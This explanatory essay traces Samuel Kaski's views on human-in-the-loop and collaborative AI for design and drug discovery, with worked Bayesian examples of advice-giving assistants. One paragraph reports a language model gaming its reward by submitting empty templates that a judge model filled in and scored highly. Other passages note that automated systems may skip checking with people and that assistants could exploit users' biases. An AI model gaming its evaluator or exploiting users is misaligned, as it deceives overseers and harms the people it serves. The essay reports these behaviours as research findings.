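# Samuel Kaski on keeping people in charge of decisions made with AI

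## What Kaski has said about people and AI, and how it has changed

Samuel Kaski is a professor of machine learning at Aalto University in Finland and the University of Manchester in England. He works on probabilistic machine learning, which builds statistical models from data and tracks how uncertain those models are. He sits on the board of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI researchers, and is founding director of ELLIS Institute Finland. According to ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2025), he also heads the Manchester Centre for AI Fundamentals and the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). A decade earlier he led the Academy of Finland's centre of excellence in computational inference, which Hotakainen's *Iso data kuriin ja järjestykseen* (2015) described as aiming to turn large amounts of data into useful information.

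Alongside the statistics, Kaski works on collaborative machine learning, which is how a biography from AI Decisions CDT, a doctoral training centre, describes methods that work well with human experts in design tasks and in chains of decisions. Such an arrangement is usually called human in the loop, meaning that a person supplies knowledge, feedback or decisions while an AI system is working. The phrase covers both a doctor who answers a program's questions about which genes matter and one who asks a program for advice and then picks the treatment. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that several systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop instead, because "the human is in control of the system" and the AI plays a supporting role. Kaski has used "human in the loop" for both arrangements, which makes some of his statements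 easy to misread.

In Kaski's work, an AI assistant is a system that recommends steps to a person pursuing a goal. It doesn't have to be a chatbot; one of his examples suggests sights to add to a day trip. The assistant chooses its recommendations using a user model, a mathematical description of the person's goals, knowledge and limits. In the debate about AI safety, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want from it, and oversight means people's ability to check, correct and stop it. Kaski's public statements deal mostly with alignment on a small scale, in which a system tries to work out the goal of one person doing a task.

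### The position in two versions

Kaski stated this position most firmly in *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, written with two Aalto colleagues, the doctoral candidate Sebastiaan De Peuter and the cognitive scientist Antti Oulasvirta, and published in a journal in 2023. De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) wrote that AI for designers "should aim to cooperate, not automate". In their scheme the designer "remains the primary actor in the design process". The assistant proposes changes, and the designer accepts one or makes a different change. They criticised an earlier method for giving the assistant "complete autonomy", because the person then has to watch carefully for its mistakes. They use "design" broadly, to include bridges, drug molecules and holiday plans, but they did not offer their approach as a rule for every use of AI.

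Four years later, Kaski put it differently in FCAI's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*, an article about a large research grant. He said he was working towards "a future where humans are involved one way or the other", and that the scientifically interesting challenge is "how do we automate with humans explicitly in the loop".

In the 2021 paper, automation was something for AI to avoid, while in the 2025 remark it was AI's job, as long as people were involved "one way or the other". That condition is loose, since it covers both a scientist who makes every decision and one who occasionally answers a question from the system. Some of the difference may come from the occasion, because the first statement was in a considered paper by three authors and the second was a comment to a university writer. But the record in between suggests that Kaski's emphasis did change.

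### From a search engine to user intent

Kaski and FCAI trace the whole line of work to a search engine project in the early 2010s, described in FCAI's July 2021 interview article *How modeling user intent could revolutionize what we can do with AI*. The engine was for people who were not quite sure what they were looking for. As someone searched, it built a model of what that person seemed to want and used the model to suggest keywords that extended the original query. Kaski said his group realised that people need the same help in problem-solving "far beyond the original context". The project also led to a company, Etsimo Healthcare. The article looks back about ten years, and such accounts tend to simplify events, but Kaski's own slides from 2020 support the early date. They include an information-retrieval tool called IntentRadar, with references going back to 2013.

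The lesson from the search engine became FCAI's common aim, which it states as "AI-assisted decision-making, design and modeling". By this it means tools that help people decide and design better, in fields from personalised medicine to materials. FCAI wants these tools to be trustworthy and understandable and to work with little data. It says they need models of their users as well as of the world. But one of its seven research programmes, Autonomous AI, under Ville Kyrki, studies how systems can operate safely on their own over long periods.

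Kaski explained his view of the user's role most clearly in a keynote at PAKDD, a data-mining conference, in May 2020. *Data analysis with humans*, the slides for the talk, arranged types of problem by how much they need a user present, from "only little" to "a lot", and marked one region as interesting for new machine learning. He then described three roles for the user.

In the first role, the user is a data source. A program that has to predict how well a treatment will work may have thousands of measurements but few patients, so an expert tells it which measurements are relevant. The program selects the questions the expert answers. In the second role, the user is an active agent with a goal and a plan, who may deliberately steer the system, as participants did in one experiment Kaski presented. In the third role, the user is a decision maker, and the program selects its questions to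 suit the decision the user faces, such as which of two treatments to give a patient.

So in the keynote Kaski moved towards giving the person more to do. The reason he gave was practical, and he did not argue anywhere in the slides from a person's right to decide. On one slide he asks, "Ever tried to get an AI system to actually do stuff?" and answers that this would go much better if the system understood that its user has a goal. He also noted that users' active behaviour improved performance in the steering experiment.

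By the summer of 2021, this had become a general criticism of AI. Kaski told FCAI in the July interview that current systems could work independently when given a precise goal, but that when users cannot clearly formulate what they want, "AI cannot help". He concluded that the number of problems AI could solve was "extremely limited", a judgment that applies only to the systems of 2021. FCAI proposed AI that shows people alternative choices and their outcomes, so that they can decide on their next steps as they go.

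The same month, Kaski received funding for the idea as one of the first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows, a British scheme. His project, which applied the search-engine idea at the scale of a laboratory, appears in the UK government's list, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, as "Human-AI Research Teams - Steering AI in Experimental Design". In University of Manchester's *New Human-AI Research Teams could be the future of research* (2021), Kaski called for assistants that "learn to work well with humans and complement their skills". The project was to apply them to medical diagnosis and treatment, to experiments in synthetic biology and drug design, and to digital twins, which are virtual copies of, for example, patients, buildings or cities. Aalto University's *Samuel Kaski receives major international funding for the development of AI methods* puts the public funding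 at a little over €5 million, for a research group over five years. In the same article, Kaski described the project "as compatible to FCAI research as possible".

### Reliability, workload and automation

By November 2023, Kaski had a second complaint, about reliability. In *Future of AI*, a set of slides from that month, Kaski wrote that "Machine learning does not work", then on the next slide narrowed the claim to a question about how to allow for the different conditions a system meets after deployment. Robust deployment was the second of three challenges in the talk. The first was how to combine foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many current tools, and the third was how to improve the research and development process. Kaski's wording of the three challenges does not mention a user who cannot state a goal.

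Kaski had not dropped the older theme, however. In February 2024 he helped organise a one-day programme on collaborative AI, which FCAI and its partners ran at the AAAI conference in Vancouver. Nearly 400 people registered. In FCAI's *Bridge program at AAAI focused on collaborative AI and modelling of humans*, he said that tools for hard problems "work better when they incorporate data and knowledge about humans". He and De Peuter also gave a tutorial on why collaborative AI needs better user models. Kaski's part covered two difficulties: such models take a lot of computation, and users differ in how much they know about the subject.

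The two themes came together in 2025, when the European Research Council awarded Kaski an Advanced Grant. Tech.eu's *Finland's new AI powerhouse* (2025) reports that the grant was worth €2.5 million and was the only one of its kind to go to Finland in that round. The five-year project addresses failures "out of distribution", meaning in conditions that differ from those in a system's training data. It looks at these failures within the research and development cycle, in which people design something, build it, test it and learn from the result. Kaski wants to add a second, inner cycle in which the system works with simulations, queries an expert and relearns from the answers.

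In 2021 the system needed people because only they could find out what they wanted. The grant article also includes experts to remedy a technical weakness, since their knowledge can stand in for data that would be costly or impossible to collect. Kaski told FCAI only that this "may be a way around" the problem, and his condition was "including the expert in the loop, while aiming to minimize their workload". That is sensible because experts are busy and expensive, but an expert who is asked to do less also has fewer chances to object, unless someone designs those chances into the system. The designer in the 2021 paper fits what Natarajan and colleagues call AI-in-the-loop, while the expert in the inner cycle looks more like the data source of the 2020 keynote.

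The early argument appears again in the grant article, where FCAI's writer explains that AI will have to understand scientists' "often tacit objectives", goals they have but cannot fully state. The writer also describes a virtual laboratory in which AI assists the scientists and "part of the scientific process can be automated", then assures readers that automation is not there to remove scientists from the process. Kaski may well agree with that assurance, but the article does not quote him saying it.

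Later in 2025 Kaski went further towards automation. In *Keys to growth*, an Aalto University article on basic research, he spoke of using AI to improve the research cycle, by making it "either automatic" or bringing the human expert into it. He said either could have huge effects, from screening drug molecules to developing energy solutions. Read literally, this makes the human expert optional, which is hard to reconcile with "one way or the other" and harder to reconcile with "cooperate, not automate".

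It is unclear how much this one sentence shows about Kaski's view. The English text is a translation, so the word "either" may partly reflect the translator's choice, and the article is mainly about why basic research deserves patient funding. The most likely reading seems to be that some steps of the cycle could run by themselves while others keep an expert, which would agree with the partial automation in the grant article. But neither article contains a rule for which steps should stay with people, so an expert could be "involved" in very few of them.

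Kaski's reported statements around the launch of ELLIS Institute Finland, a partnership of 13 universities, do not address people's role in decisions made with AI. At the pre-launch in May 2025, according to Aalto University's *New Fundamentals*, he spoke of renewing research and development "by making machine learning better and more widely applicable". He said much the same at the official opening in November. The ELLIS network's announcement of the opening lists "human-AI teamwork" among the institute's goals, but that is the network's wording, and the line about "human-centered, beneficial, and safe AI" is from its president, Serge Belongie (ELLIS, 2025). At the scientific seminar the next day, Kaski talked about rigorous methods and collaboration across disciplines (ELLIS, 2025).

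There is little on record from Kaski on this subject in 2026. In an April interview, Aalto University's *ELLIS Institute Finland is launching machine learning fundamentals out of the lab*, he announced plans for a nationwide foundation model for Finnish healthcare. It is to "support real-time clinical decision-making" and reach its users through virtual laboratories that "combine human expertise with simulations". This supporting role is consistent with what he has long said about medicine. In *Machines to make sense of our health*, an undated first-person piece, he likewise hoped for predictions that assist clinicians with diagnoses. The interview did not cover who makes the final decision when the clinician and the model disagree. Kaski is also not among the listed guests in the Finnish-language series on Aalto University's *Podcast about artificial intelligence*, although his institute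 helped to produce it.

### Who speaks of agency and control

Some of the clearest statements about people keeping control of decisions come from Kaski's colleagues. Andrew Howes, a cognitive scientist in Exeter who was a visiting researcher at FCAI in 2020–21 and has published with Kaski, made one in the same Aalto University article as the "either automatic" remark, so the two are easy to confuse. Discussing a doctor and a patient choosing a treatment, Howes stressed that decision-making power does not pass to the AI model. He argued that the person "always knows the context", much of which is beyond the AI's understanding.

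A poster for *Interactive AI*, one of FCAI's research programmes, says AI must work "in a way that does not diminish people's autonomy and competence". Kaski directs the centre, but Oulasvirta is the professor in charge of this programme. The poster also promises AI that will boost the "felt autonomy and competence" of its human partner rather than automate tasks or replace people. Felt autonomy is a weaker goal than autonomy, because a person can feel in charge of a choice that a system has already narrowed to one sensible option.

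Kaski himself rarely uses this vocabulary. "Control" occurs in his paper with De Peuter and Oulasvirta. They wrote that keeping the designer in the loop reduces "frustration due to a lack of control", and they objected to another kind of assistant because it left the human with only limited control. "Agency" occurs in the 2020 keynote, in an extract from a workshop paper that Kaski wrote with Mustafa Mert Çelikok, Tomi Peltola and Pedram Daee, but there it has a technical meaning. The four ranked user models by how active the user is assumed to be. The lowest level is a user whose behaviour is fixed in advance, followed by one who only reacts, one who plans, and one who plans while forming a picture of a system that is itself adapting. A higher level of agency in this sense means that the software makes richer assumptions about the user, which does not give the user any more power over the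 outcome.

In the interviews and announcements from 2021 to 2026, Kaski is not quoted using the word "agency" or "control". He talks of experts in the loop, of skills that complement each other and of outputs that "make sense to users". The closest he comes to "control" is the word "steering" in the title of his fellowship. Calling him a defender of human agency or human control is therefore a reader's summary, which fits the 2021 paper but is a generous reading of his 2025 remarks.

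## Why Kaski thinks AI needs people in the decision

Kaski gives two practical reasons for involving people: people often can't tell a machine what they want, and a trained model becomes unreliable in conditions its data don't cover. He has made both arguments briefly in public, and most of the missing steps are in papers he co-wrote.

### Goals that people cannot state

In the 2021 announcement from the University of Manchester, Kaski used drug design as his example. The most advanced tools could already generate candidate molecules for a precise objective, he said, but people find such an objective hard to write. If they get it slightly wrong, the system "will very cleverly produce results we do not want". Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

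1. A system that optimises needs a goal precise enough to compute.
2. People often can't state their goal that precisely, least of all at the start of research.
3. A system that optimises an imperfect statement of the goal will find solutions that fit the statement and disappoint the person.
4. So a person has to stay involved while the system works, in order to correct the goal.

*Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) gives several reasons why people can't just state their goal. Users may not know yet what is feasible, or they may be unable to put the outcome they want into words. Some would rather not spell out every detail, though that is a matter of patience and a longer form might solve it. The problem is harder in drug design, because even experts don't yet know all the properties they should ask for.

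*Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022), which Kaski wrote with researchers at Aalto and the drug company AstraZeneca, describes how chemists currently use software to design molecules. The chemist designs a scoring function, a formula that gives every candidate molecule a number between 0 and 1, instead of designing the molecule directly. The chemist picks the properties that matter, such as molecular weight or the number of aromatic rings, and sets a desirable range and a weight for each. A program called REINVENT then builds molecules symbol by symbol, scores them, and adjusts itself to produce high-scoring ones more often.

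One standard way to combine equally weighted properties is to multiply their scores and take the nth root, where n is the number of properties. Suppose a chemist uses three properties. Molecule A scores 0.8 on each, so its total is 0.8. Molecule B scores 0.95 on each, so its total is 0.95, but it falls apart in water, and the chemist didn't think to include stability. The formula doesn't penalize this flaw, so training makes molecules like B more common. The chemist notices the problem in the output and adds stability as a fourth property, on which A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.1. A's total stays at 0.8, while B's drops to about 0.54, the fourth root of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1. The generator then runs again and may produce molecules that score well because the chemist left out some other property.

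This happens with real generators too. In *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (2023), one type of agent earned high rewards for molecules with long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms. The researchers also tried an augmented scoring function, which at first seemed to favour chemically relevant molecules. But when they let the agents try ten times as many molecules, some found unrealistic ones that scored well on that function too. A scoring function may therefore look sound only because the search was too short to expose its flaws.

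Alignment researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports a case from outside chemistry. The researchers were training a language model to propose scientific ideas, with a second model as judge, which also had the abstract containing the right answer. The first model learned to submit an empty template with a placeholder for the idea, and the judge filled in the idea itself and gave full marks. Average reward rose from near zero to near one in about five rounds of training. The researchers found the problem by reading outputs that had earned full marks, then changed the judge.

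Anyone can see what is wrong with an empty template, but a chemist will find it harder to spot faults in generated molecules. Sundin and colleagues say that even after automatic filtering, hundreds or thousands of molecules remain, about ten times as many as people can evaluate. Some faults will also show up only in an experiment. The argument is therefore a good reason not to let an optimiser pursue an imperfect goal unsupervised, but it doesn't establish that the person supervising will catch the error.

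The argument also needs to explain why the person couldn't help write a better goal and then leave. De Peuter and colleagues answer that designers develop their goals by working on the design. Someone planning a day trip can't say how many museums would be too many before seeing what else the city has. Questioning people in advance is also slow, since it can take hundreds of questions to pin down a goal of any complexity. But the argument depends on the claim that goals form during the work, because if people knew their goals beforehand, a better questionnaire would be enough.

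It also helps against the more radical proposal of not asking the chemist at all. *Automating reward function configuration for drug design* (2023) describes a method that learns the scoring function from project data, and compares the results with the functions people had written for four real drug projects. The method seems promising for projects that have already produced plenty of data about their goal. It is less useful at the start of a new project, when Kaski thinks people know least about their goal.

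### Stuart Russell's version of the problem

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has the same worry on a much larger scale. In HIIT's 2022 interview *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, given before a keynote at a conference that Aalto and FCAI helped to host, he called it the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. He pointed out that people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks for coffee, for example, doesn't add that it shouldn't cost a thousand euros.

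Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to benefit people, but that are "explicitly uncertain about what that means". Such a machine would be cautious and ask permission before changing things. Much of this overlaps with Kaski's position. Both think people don't fully know what they want until they experience it, and the assistant that De Peuter and colleagues built keeps several hypotheses about the designer's goal.

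Kaski and Russell differ over who acts. Russell and colleagues at Berkeley developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works alongside a person towards a goal that only the person knows. De Peuter and colleagues called it similar to their own framework, but faulted it for giving the assistant "complete autonomy". Russell's proposal keeps people safe because the machine's uncertainty about the goal leads it to check with them, so a machine that was confident and wrong might not check. In Kaski's arrangement, the designer makes every change, however confident the assistant is, and can turn down a bad suggestion that results from a wrong guess about the goal. The drawback is that someone has to be there at every step, which is workable for planning a molecule but not for a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute.

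The stakes also differ. Russell is concerned with systems more intelligent than people, and wants a guarantee that people "retain control". In Kaski's drug example, the harm from a badly stated goal is a batch of unwanted molecules. Kaski's remedy may be good for that problem without solving Russell's.

### Conditions that the data do not cover

Kaski's second argument is about the limits of training data. In FCAI's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*, he said that a model works in a new setting only if its training data represent that setting, and that this "seldom holds, because life happens". This problem is especially likely in research and design, because making something new means going beyond the existing data. The system then needs information from another source, and a domain expert knows things that the data don't contain.

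Drug design is another example. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, which Kaski co-wrote, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict whether a molecule would act on DRD2, a dopamine receptor, using only 240 molecules built around two basic structures. They then used a generator to search for molecules that met three aims, one of which was a high score from this model. With no feedback from chemists, the top 500 molecules had an average predicted score of 0.93, but a separate model, which the team treated as the truth, gave them an average of 0.50.

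Here the researchers had chosen the right goal, but their way of measuring it was faulty. The predictor's errors grew as the generator moved away from molecules like the original 240. An optimiser makes this problem worse than chance alone would, because it searches for high scores, including those that are high by mistake.

An expert can sometimes do better than a model, because the expert may know how the data came about. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors offer only to the most severely ill. The percentage of patients cured will then make the treatment look worse than it is, and a model fitted to the percentages can't correct for that unless somebody tells it who got the treatment.

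But experts also learn from a limited sample, their own experience. Nahal and colleagues assumed in their simulations that the expert's answers were right on average. When they brought in three real chemists, two were unfamiliar with DRD2 and misunderstood the on-screen question. Sundin and colleagues also note that medicinal chemists differ greatly in how they judge molecules and sometimes contradict themselves. Kaski stated his claim for experts cautiously, and the evidence would not support a stronger one.

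Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2025), including Kaski, say in *Virtual Laboratories* that drug candidates must still be tested in the laboratory, whatever the software predicts. Because laboratory tests are slow and expensive, Nahal and colleagues use a chemist's judgment as a cheaper substitute between tests. The chemist's workload has to stay small, because having a chemist judge thousands of molecules is no longer cheap and a tired chemist makes mistakes. Sundin and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 judgments, and Nahal and colleagues asked for judgments in small batches to reduce fatigue and boredom. With so few questions available, the software has to choose them carefully, so it also determines what the expert sees.

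### Will these reasons last?

Kaski bases both arguments on people's usefulness, not on a right to decide or on the view that patients should choose their own treatment even if a machine would choose better. Because they depend on usefulness, these arguments can weaken as AI improves, and AI has improved a great deal since Kaski first made them.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had long failed to find a proof, so Claude could hardly have learned it from its training data. That counts against any broad claim that AI fails at new work. But mathematics has an unusual advantage, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, as this one is, however unfamiliar the step. Nobody has a checker like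 that for drug molecules. The second argument therefore looks strongest where the work is new and checking it is expensive.

The proof is much less of a problem for the argument about goals, because the goal was completely specified. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Understanding the proof is a vaguer goal and is taking longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

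Results on less clearly defined work give Kaski's view more support. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the same model tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and it averaged 65%. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

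Epoch's results are weaker support than they look. Epoch graded the work against a rubric, so somebody could say what good work would be, and the models fell short of it. They lacked skill, which can improve quickly. Anthropic's best model averaged 65% in October, and its successor averaged about 82% in November.

Experts can still add to what current models know. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), a language model drafted rules for configuring software and human experts reviewed them. This approach ranked best on seven of eight tasks when compared with ten automated methods. But the experts were correcting a draft, which is a smaller job than supplying the knowledge themselves. On one task, two experts approved different sets of rules, and the overall rankings were the same with either set.

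Kaski could defend the argument about goals well by replying that people must still decide what they want, even as solvers improve. Sundin and colleagues mention that making a drug more soluble can make it less stable in the body. A perfect generator could show a chemist every possible compromise between solubility and stability, but someone would still have to choose which one the project should accept. The reply does not defend the second argument, in which the expert makes up for missing data, because that expert becomes less necessary as models improve or experiments get cheaper.

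Even for goals, how much AI needs people depends on what they contribute. An AI system might become very good at working out what people want. Çelikok and colleagues write that, if the process goes properly, the result will be the same as if the user had been able to state the whole goal at the outset. On that view, the person mainly provides clues, and a system that needed fewer clues would need the person less. But they also write that users' goals may change as they learn more about the task. If a chemist settles on a compromise only after seeing the candidates, the system had no complete goal to discover beforehand, and if it went ahead without asking, it would be making part of the decision itself.

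## How an assistant can advise without taking over

Only the user can change the design, so the kind of assistant Kaski's group proposes can influence it only by making suggestions. The assistant treats the user's response to each suggestion as evidence about the goal and uses that evidence to choose the next suggestion.

### The advice cycle

De Peuter and colleagues outlined this cycle in 2021. De Peuter and Kaski developed it into a full mathematical method in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) and compared it with automation. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has never watched this user pursue this goal, so it has to learn while it helps.

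The assistant starts with a set of hypotheses about the user. Each one combines a possible goal, g, with possible limits, l, such as a habit of ignoring distant options, and has a probability P(g, l). One round then goes like this:

1. The assistant recommends a change, r. In the 2021 design, the user also sees what the change would lead to, such as the new route and cost of a day trip.
2. The user makes a choice, c, which may be to accept the recommendation, make a different change or leave the design alone.
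3. The assistant updates the probability of every hypothesis.
4. It plans a new recommendation for the design as it now stands.

The update uses Bayes' rule:

P(g, l | c, r) = P(c | r, g, l) × P(g, l) / P(c | r)

The user model gives P(c | r, g, l), the probability that a user with goal g and limits l would make choice c after seeing recommendation r. Dividing by P(c | r), the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

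In De Peuter and Kaski's user model, the user first thinks of a change, usually a fairly good one, and then decides whether to switch to the assistant's. The probability of switching is

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much better the assistant's suggestion is than the user's own idea, and β is how reliably the user can tell. If the two are equally good, the user switches half the time. The worse the suggestion, the less likely the user is to take it.

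The simplest way to rank recommendations is by their average worth over the possible goals:

EV(r) = Σ P(g) × U(r, g)

Here U(r, g) is what the recommended option is worth to someone with goal g. This would be enough if users always did as the assistant suggested. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant also has to allow for refusals and for what it will learn from them, so it uses a longer formula, which in simplified notation is

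V(r) = Σ P(g, l) × Σ P(c | r, g, l) × [gain from c under g + γ × V(next)]

The outer sum runs over the hypotheses and the inner sum over the user's possible choices. V(next) is the value of the best advice in the following round, after the design and the probabilities have changed, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later gains less weight. Because V(next) depends on the updated probabilities, a suggestion can be worth making mainly because different kinds of user would react to it differently.

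No computer can work through every possible future, so the program samples them. It draws one hypothetical user, simulates that user's reactions to some advice, and repeats this 750,000 times when planning a day trip. A single run, with up to 30 user interactions, took about ten hours of processor time on average, which is far too slow for a real designer unless the work runs on many processors at once.

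### A molecule that the chemist turns down

Suppose a chemist has either goal A or goal B, and the assistant starts by treating them as equally likely. Molecule X is worth 9 under A and 2 under B, while molecule Y is worth 4 under A and 6 under B. X is worth an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5 and Y an average of 5.0, so the assistant suggests X.

The chemist rejects it. According to the user model, a chemist with goal A would do this with probability 0.2, and a chemist with goal B with probability 0.6. The new probability of B is therefore

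(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.75

With A down to 0.25, X is now worth only 3.75 on average and Y is worth 5.5, so the assistant suggests Y.

The same numbers show why advice can beat automation. A system that had to choose on its own at the start would pick X and score 5.5 on average. If the assistant suggests X first, then Y after a refusal, and the chemist always takes Y, the average is

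0.5 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6) = 6.2

The chemist's chance to refuse is worth 0.7 here, even though this chemist accepts the wrong molecule 40% of the time under goal B.

### When the refusal is a mistake

Suppose that half of the chemists with goal A misjudge X, perhaps because it resembles a molecule that once failed, and so reject it with probability 0.6, just as chemists with goal B do. The assistant then has three hypotheses: a chemist with goal A who judges X correctly (0.25), a chemist with goal A who misjudges it (0.25) and a chemist with goal B (0.5). After one refusal, their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Y still leads, but only by 5.2 to 4.8.

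Before the refusal, the chemist was twice as likely to have goal B as to be mistaken. That ratio is still two to one, and will stay there however often the chemist turns X down, because both kinds of chemist refuse equally often. But the chemist with goal B should get Y, while the mistaken one would do better with an explanation of what is good about X.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from the choices they make, and this ambiguity is one of its basic limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would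 produce that behaviour from that reward function. The chemist's refusals of X could come from wanting A and misjudging X, from wanting B and judging X correctly, or even from wanting the worst possible molecule and always choosing what least serves that aim.

More data won't solve this, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either. Reversing both the goal and the planner produces the same behaviour and makes the description hardly any longer. Another very simple explanation is that whatever people do is exactly what they want, so nobody ever makes a mistake. The explanation most of us would call reasonable is probably more complicated than these, because it has to spell out human biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann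 argued this last point only informally.

An observer therefore needs some assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Çelikok and colleagues accept the result and want to take the missing assumptions from psychology and cognitive science. In an assistant, these assumptions go into the user model, so whoever writes that model helps decide which refusals count as errors.

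### Advice against automation

De Peuter and Kaski made the problem manageable by allowing only a few kinds of error. They tested the assistant on two tasks, using only simulated users.

In the day-trip task, the user chose among 100 sights for a trip of up to 12 hours. About half the users had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After two interactions, the assistant could identify whether a user had this bias with 95% accuracy, because its model already specified the exact form of the bias. Versions that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, produced significantly worse trips after 11 interactions than the version that inferred it for each user.

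De Peuter and Kaski compared this with several forms of automation. One program watched the user for a while, inferred the goal and took over. Another asked the user to compare pairs of trips before it took over, and a third acted by itself but could hand control back for a step when it was uncertain. Over 75 runs, users who received only advice had significantly better trips than users of any of these programs from 18 interactions onwards. Advice started slowly because users had to add every sight themselves. An assistant that could either give advice or change the trip itself was ahead of all the automated programs from 8 interactions onwards.

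The other task was managing stock. The user decided how much of three products to make in each of 50 periods, without knowing exactly what customers would buy. Some users expected too much demand and others too little. The average scores over 20 complete runs were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Automation that knows the user's true goal | 187.6 |
| Advice alone | 185.5 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 |
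| Watch the user, then automate | 165.6 |
| Automate, with the option of handing back control | 163.1 |
| No assistance | 123.7 |

Advice alone did almost as well as a system that had been told the goal. The program that could hand back control never did so in this task. De Peuter and Kaski built it to represent methods such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped develop, so its result gives some support to the worry that a machine may not check with people when it should. But it was their own version of the method, and they tested it on one small problem.

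They think advice did better mainly because users ignore most bad advice, whereas a bad change by an automated system goes straight into the design. They don't think it did better because the assistant was better at working out goals, since the differences in accuracy were too small.

According to the paper's abstract, combining advice with automation "outperforms advice alone at the cost of losing some safety guarantees". In the full results, automation saved users effort but didn't always get them a better result. The mixed assistant did better on day trips, and in the stock task it did best when the user took between 19 and 49 actions. Over the complete stock task, however, advice alone scored higher.

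If the assistant can only advise, nothing changes unless the user changes it. Once it can also act, the user can't interrupt it if it acts badly. A user might later remove an unwanted museum from a day trip, but in the stock task it is usually impossible to return to the starting point. Even advice alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome or that the user will recognise bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that the protection depends on users tending to reject bad suggestions, and they designed their simulated users to be good at this. In the day-trip task, β was ten times higher when the user judged a suggestion than when the user thought of a change. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with a very accurate user model could exploit the user's biases.

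When De Peuter and Kaski repeated the day-trip experiment with users who had no anchoring bias, adding automation made no significant difference. The mixed assistant's advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from adding sights that biased users would have refused. This helped in the simulation because a user's goal included only topics and ticket prices, so a refusal to go far could only be an error. A real visitor with a bad knee, however, would refuse for a good reason. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that the assistant would mistake this refusal for an error, but the visitor could keep refusing if the assistant could only give advice.

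Kaski's case depends on goals that develop during the work, which these simulations also leave out. In 2021 De Peuter and colleagues criticised older methods for assuming that preferences stay the same, yet the simulated users in the 2022 experiments each had one fixed goal. The assistant treated every choice as evidence about that goal, so if a real chemist changed goals halfway through a project, the earlier choices would mislead it. Çelikok and colleagues list changing goals among the unsolved problems.

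### Better models of how people choose

Even with a fixed goal, people's choices can depend on what else is on offer. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, including Howes and Kaski, 2024) gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%.

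The usual method for learning preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, can't explain this. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(β × value), so adding an option can only make the existing ones less likely to be chosen. An assistant using it would overestimate how much people value the London trip.

The 2024 model assumes that people have only a rough sense of what each option is worth, so they also compare options feature by feature. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and people take that as a sign that the option with coffee is a good choice. The exact calculation was too slow to use, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it.

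They tested the model on four existing datasets of real people's choices about hotels, cars, rental properties and the shapes of voting districts. One version could also learn how one feature affects the weight of another, and it predicted choices significantly better than the older models on three of the four datasets. An older model did better on cars, possibly because there were too few examples to train the new one properly.

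The voting districts allowed a more direct test. Participants had judged which of two districts was more compact, and small groups had separately ranked larger sets. The researchers used the paired choices to infer what people valued, then compared the result with the rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, the new model scored 0.62 and the best older model scored 0.29.

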